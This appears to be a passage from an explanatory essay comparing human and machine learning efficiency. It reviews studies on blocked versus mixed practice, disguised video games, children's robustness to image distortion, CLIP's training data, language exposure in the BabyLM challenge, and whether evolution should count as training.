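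One explanation is that people are slow to change their idea of which task they are doing. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* built this into a network by letting the signal for the previous task linger into the next trial. When the tasks alternated constantly, the signals blurred together and the network confused the two rules. When the tasks came in blocks, the signal was nearly always correct. The network also learned to use different units for each task, which protected the first rule while it learned the second.

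However, blocked practice is not always better for people. In one categorization experiment, it helped when a simple rule, such as one based on line length, separated the categories. When the categories depended on a combination of length and angle that was hard to put into words, people learned somewhat better from mixed examples, as networks do.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) argues that both patterns can arise in one network because it has two ways of learning. If there is a simple rule, the network can work it out through in-context learning, which benefits from seeing related examples together. Otherwise, in-context learning fails and the errors drive learning in the weights, which benefits from mixed examples.

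Their test of existing language models is more convincing than their results from small networks trained on blocked tasks. In the test, each coloured animal belongs at a point on a grid. The colour might determine the horizontal position and the animal the vertical one, so a learner who knows where blue things and alligators go can place a blue alligator without having seen one. Learners studied nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. In the original experiment, 47 of 58 people managed this after blocked practice, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice.

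Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 received the same nine examples in their prompts. Both generalised well, and both did better when the examples came in blocks, although nobody had trained them on this kind of task. They must therefore have learned to benefit from blocks by training on ordinary text, perhaps because writers tend to keep related points together. People may benefit from blocks for a different reason.

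### What remains after the session

In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting only because it doesn't change the model's weights. The model keeps its old skills but loses the new one when the session ends, unless the software running the model saved written notes.

| Way of learning | New skill afterwards | Old skills afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Lost | Unchanged |
| In-context learning with saved notes | As good as the notes | Unchanged, unless the notes mislead the model |
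| Fine-tuning | Kept | At risk |
| Human practice | Partly kept, and quicker to relearn | Mostly kept, with some interference |

Most commercial assistants rely on saved notes, which can preserve a fact such as "the second calendar tool is broken" almost perfectly. Notes are less suited to preserving a skill that is hard to describe, such as recognising one person's slurred speech. They also lose detail each time the software summarises them, as happened in Dennis and colleagues' test.

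Starting each session afresh can also be useful. An agent that drew a wrong conclusion in one session will not act on it in the next, unless it wrote the conclusion down. A British driver who returns home after two weeks of driving on the right in France may drift to the wrong side of the road, but a model that followed French rules in one session does not carry the habit into the next.

People also seem to face a tradeoff between learning something quickly and remembering it. In experiments that Russin and colleagues review, people who have only a few things to learn can hold them in working memory and soon make almost no mistakes. With more to learn, they improve more slowly but remember each item better later. This is probably because mistakes drive the slower kind of learning, so people who make few of them store less in long-term memory.

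Russin and colleagues reproduced this in a network that could learn both from its context and by changing its weights. During training, they randomly blocked some of the examples in its context. The more they blocked, the more mistakes the network made and the longer it took to learn, but the better it did when they later removed the context entirely and tested what it had kept.

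## How much of the difference comes from earlier experience?

People and models come to a new task with such different earlier experience that speed alone doesn't show which learns better. To find out how much that experience matters, researchers have disguised the things it helps people recognise, and have measured or controlled what people and models have seen.

### A video game without familiar objects

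Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made a game in which the player must pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that disguised parts of the game without changing its layout or shortest solution. A different group of 120 online workers played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
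|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Same as the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
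| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped people. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. More general expectations mattered even more, such as expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating and similar-looking things to behave alike.

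The fully disguised game, which took players about 20 minutes, kept normal gravity and controls. When the researchers turned the original game on its side, so that things fell sideways, people took about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect. The 20-minute figure may understate how hard the disguised game was, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay.

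The full game was too hard for the machine learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller one. People finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs, and needed about 6,500 when the objects were disguised. The program needed about 4 million either way. In further tests, it slowed down significantly only when similar things no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many inputs. This is probably because its convolutional network detects the same patterns everywhere in the picture, which builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

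The program's results also make it less likely that people slowed down just because the disguised pictures were more complex. But those results include only the runs in which the program eventually succeeded.

Even without the visual clues, people seem to have needed far fewer inputs than the program. At the small game's rate of about 50 inputs per second, 20 minutes comes to 60,000 inputs, and people were playing a larger game. This doesn't prove that people have a better way of learning, because they still knew how gravity and arrow keys work and that games have goals.

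Experience can also make people explore too little. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they could find rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Two hours of Atari

Machines can now learn Atari games in about as much playing time as people, without anything like a human childhood. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester it was compared with had about two hours of practice. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero passed the tester's level, by median score across 26 games, after two hours of play on each.

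EfficientZero started each game with random weights, so better learning methods must account for much of the improvement. It builds a model of the game, uses it to plan, and trains repeatedly on the same two hours of play. However, existing programs could already learn the 26 games to some extent. The games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, which has rare rewards and inspired the key-and-door game of Dubey and colleagues.

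### How much have children seen?

If people cope with distorted images because they have seen so many images, young children should cope much worse than adults. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this with nine adults and 146 children aged 4 to 15. Most of them saw photographs with either random black and white pixels or a distortion that smears the outlines of objects. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the children pointed to one of 16 categories.

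Children aged four to six recognised fewer objects than adults, but distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Much of the gap between children and adults came from particular categories. Children recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, for example, while adults recognised 97%. The children also did better on distorted images than networks trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet.

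Huber and colleagues estimated how many images people have seen by multiplying the time people have spent awake by the number of times per second that the eyes settle on something new. They also calculated lower estimates, because successive glances often show almost the same scene.

| Age | New image about every eight seconds | New image about every second | New image at every glance |
|---|---|---|---|
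| 4–6 | 11 million | 85 million | 254 million |
| 7–9 | 17 million | 135 million | 405 million |
| 13–15 | 32 million | 259 million | 779 million |
| Adults | 84 million | 675 million | 2.0 billion |

The most robust network, SWAG, was about as accurate on distorted images as the teenagers. It had trained on 3.6 billion images, twice each, which is over nine times the highest estimate of what a teenager has seen.

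For another network, BiT-M, the result depends on whether repeated images count. BiT-M was about as robust as a child of six or seven and had trained on 14 million different images, which is close to the lowest estimates in the table. But it trained on each image 30 times, for a total of 420 million. The child therefore has no advantage if only different images count, but an advantage of 25 to 40 times if repeats count too. Neither count is obviously right, because a child who stares at the same toy for an hour also sees many slightly different versions of one image.

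The evidence that robustness develops early is stronger than the evidence for how many images it takes. Between the ages of about five and 14, the estimated number of images a child has seen triples, but the effect of distortion changes little. Still, a five-year-old has been awake for roughly 27,600 hours, which is plenty of time to learn. The researchers also used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which favours people over networks.

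Children and networks also reached similar accuracy in different ways. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the youngest children went by shape 88% of the time, compared with 8% to 57% for the networks.

### Did CLIP need to see sketches?

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) investigated why CLIP recognises sketches so well by removing sketches from its training data. Researchers can't run the same experiment on adults, because they can't remove people's memories of picture books.

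Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million web images and added ImageNet. For each sketch in the test, they found the most similar ImageNet image, then removed every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million images and left the training set no closer to the test than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. They concluded that close matches explained little of CLIP's success.

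However, their method removed only sketches that closely resembled the test images. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the training data could still include sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artistic renderings had remained in the training data.

For the later study, the researchers labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from artistic renderings. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images in different mixtures of the two, and tested them on photographs and renderings that the same classifier had sorted.

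| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artistic renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images, about 8–14% of them renderings | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renderings | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renderings when its training data contained none. The gap hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close it.

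Both results make sense if CLIP can combine what it knows about dogs from photographs with what it knows about sketches from drawings of other things. It needs to have seen sketches, though not one of a similar dog. The photographs also helped, since models that had seen more of them needed fewer renderings to reach the same accuracy.

The distortions in LAION-C are rare on the web, but the best models still beat people on several of them, so the experiments above don't show that models always need training images of the same kind as the test.

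### How many words and hours of speech?

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, while *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three estimates for the first five years, which together range from 6 to 60 million words. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million words for a person of college age.

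Llama 3.2, a small language model from 2024, trained on about 9 trillion tokens. If each token counts as a word, that is 150,000 times the highest estimate for a five-year-old and 1.5 million times the lowest. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the difference at four or five orders of magnitude, or roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times. The estimates for children differ by a factor of ten, which is much smaller than the gap between children and models.

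Spoken at 150 words a minute, 6 to 60 million words would take about 700 to 6,700 hours. Whisper's 500 years of training recordings come to about 4.4 million hours, over 600 times the higher figure.

A word spoken to a child also comes with more information than the same word in a text file. A parent who says "ball" may be holding one, so counting words leaves out part of what the child learns from.

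### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the contest's results and related experiments in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. The main test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

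The best model in the review, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and their combined answers are right 96% of the time. Adults are a reasonable comparison because several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

The models did worse on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples. To turn "the boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, for instance, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first in the sentence. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words did little better than guessing on such questions, and more data within that range didn't help.

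The contest also gives models some advantages over children. Recent rules allow a model to train on its data ten times, so a model given 100 million words can process a billion. Less than a fifth of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and much of the rest was educational or artificially generated writing that no toddler would hear.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children get better at learning words as they hear more of them, whereas models gain at a constant proportional rate, even when they train on speech addressed to children. One possible reason is that each word a child knows makes the next one easier to work out. A child who understands "peel" and "eat" can guess much of what "kumquat" means from "peel the kumquat before you eat it". The finding makes it unlikely that the gap exists only because children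 start with more knowledge, since their rate of learning also changes in a way that the models' rate doesn't.

### Rival explanations

Varied training data is one explanation for good generalisation. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that variety matters in addition to the amount of data and the design of the model. If so, adding new kinds of images should help more than adding more of the same kind, as happened when artistic renderings were added to CLIP's training data. Variety is a less convincing explanation for children's efficiency, because Huber and colleagues cite recordings from head-mounted cameras showing that toddlers see a few objects over and over.

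Perhaps children's data is better in some other way. If the words themselves made it better, models should learn more from speech addressed to children than from other text. Bazin and colleagues report mixed results. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia, but the child-sized mixture did better in another experiment. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard and found that some children's transcripts were more useful than others, partly because of how the people in them interacted. Transcripts leave out gestures, faces and objects, so these studies can't rule out that children benefit from the situations in which they hear words.

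Another explanation is that people are born with useful assumptions. If so, abilities should appear early, and people should struggle when a situation violates those assumptions. Both predictions hold in the experiments on distorted images and disguised games. Dubey and colleagues also note that babies expect objects to hold together by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise a walkable step at about 18 months. Removing the expectations that appear earliest generally hurt players most. However, babies could learn these things in their first months, so the order doesn't show that the expectations are innate.

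Children also choose much of what they experience. A toddler can drop a spoon to see what happens or point at a dog to hear its name, while a language model in training normally receives whatever text comes next. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* reports that the psycholinguist Caroline Rowland and colleagues treat this kind of active engagement as central to how children learn language. If they are right, a learner who chooses what to look at should learn faster than one who is given the same amount of data. None of the experiments on children in this section tested this prediction.

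Dubey and colleagues' program could finish the small game because it had an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. A standard program without this reward did not come close to finishing, even after 10 million steps. But the program with the reward still needed about 4 million inputs, so the reward alone did not make it as efficient as people. In the think-aloud study of unfamiliar games, people explored more openly than models with specialised harnesses but took longer to recognise the rules.

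Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that people form explicit concepts and rules, which they can combine and apply to new situations, while statistical systems learn patterns that tend to fail far from the training data. If they are right, people should do better than these systems when a task combines familiar parts in a new way. The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiments.

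The child-sized language models fit this prediction, since they failed to learn the rule for forming questions. The best systems of 2026 don't fit it, because they beat the average person on grid puzzles that require new combinations of rules, and many of them write out explicit rules or programs as they work. Ilievski and colleagues, who expect progress from combining neural networks with explicit rules, might fairly reply that such systems are no longer purely statistical. But that would mean the contrast no longer separates people from machines in general.

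These explanations can all be partly true. Someone born inclined to notice objects will explore them, which produces better data. The evidence is clearest that the kind of training data matters for models and that expectations about objects matter for people. The evidence on where people's expectations come from is much weaker.

### Should evolution count as training?

Ilievski and colleagues write that people's common-sense expectations come from "evolution, experience, or both". If evolution counts as training, a child's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as a few million words, and the gap between it and a language model's training looks much smaller.

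There is a good case for counting evolution as part of earlier experience because, like training, it keeps what works and discards what doesn't. Huber and colleagues argue that an animal that needed billions of images to recognise food or a predator in the fog would not live long enough to see them all, so evolution would have strongly favoured brains that learn from little data.

But evolution can't pass on examples the way training data does. People inherit something more like the design of a learner than the contents of its memory. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes, while the three billion weights of a small language model take up about 6 gigabytes. Genes also can't teach a child what a word like "kumquat" means.

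If evolution counts as part of human experience, then a model's experience should include the many kinds of network that engineers have tried and discarded since the 1950s, because each new model benefits from that work. It seems more useful to leave out both and count only what each learner has experienced since it began learning. By that measure, children need far less language than models do.

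Evolution may still explain why children learn grammar quickly. If they do so because they inherit the right assumptions, a model with those assumptions built in should be able to learn grammar from about 50 million words. None of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed consistently reached human level, even with twice as many words.
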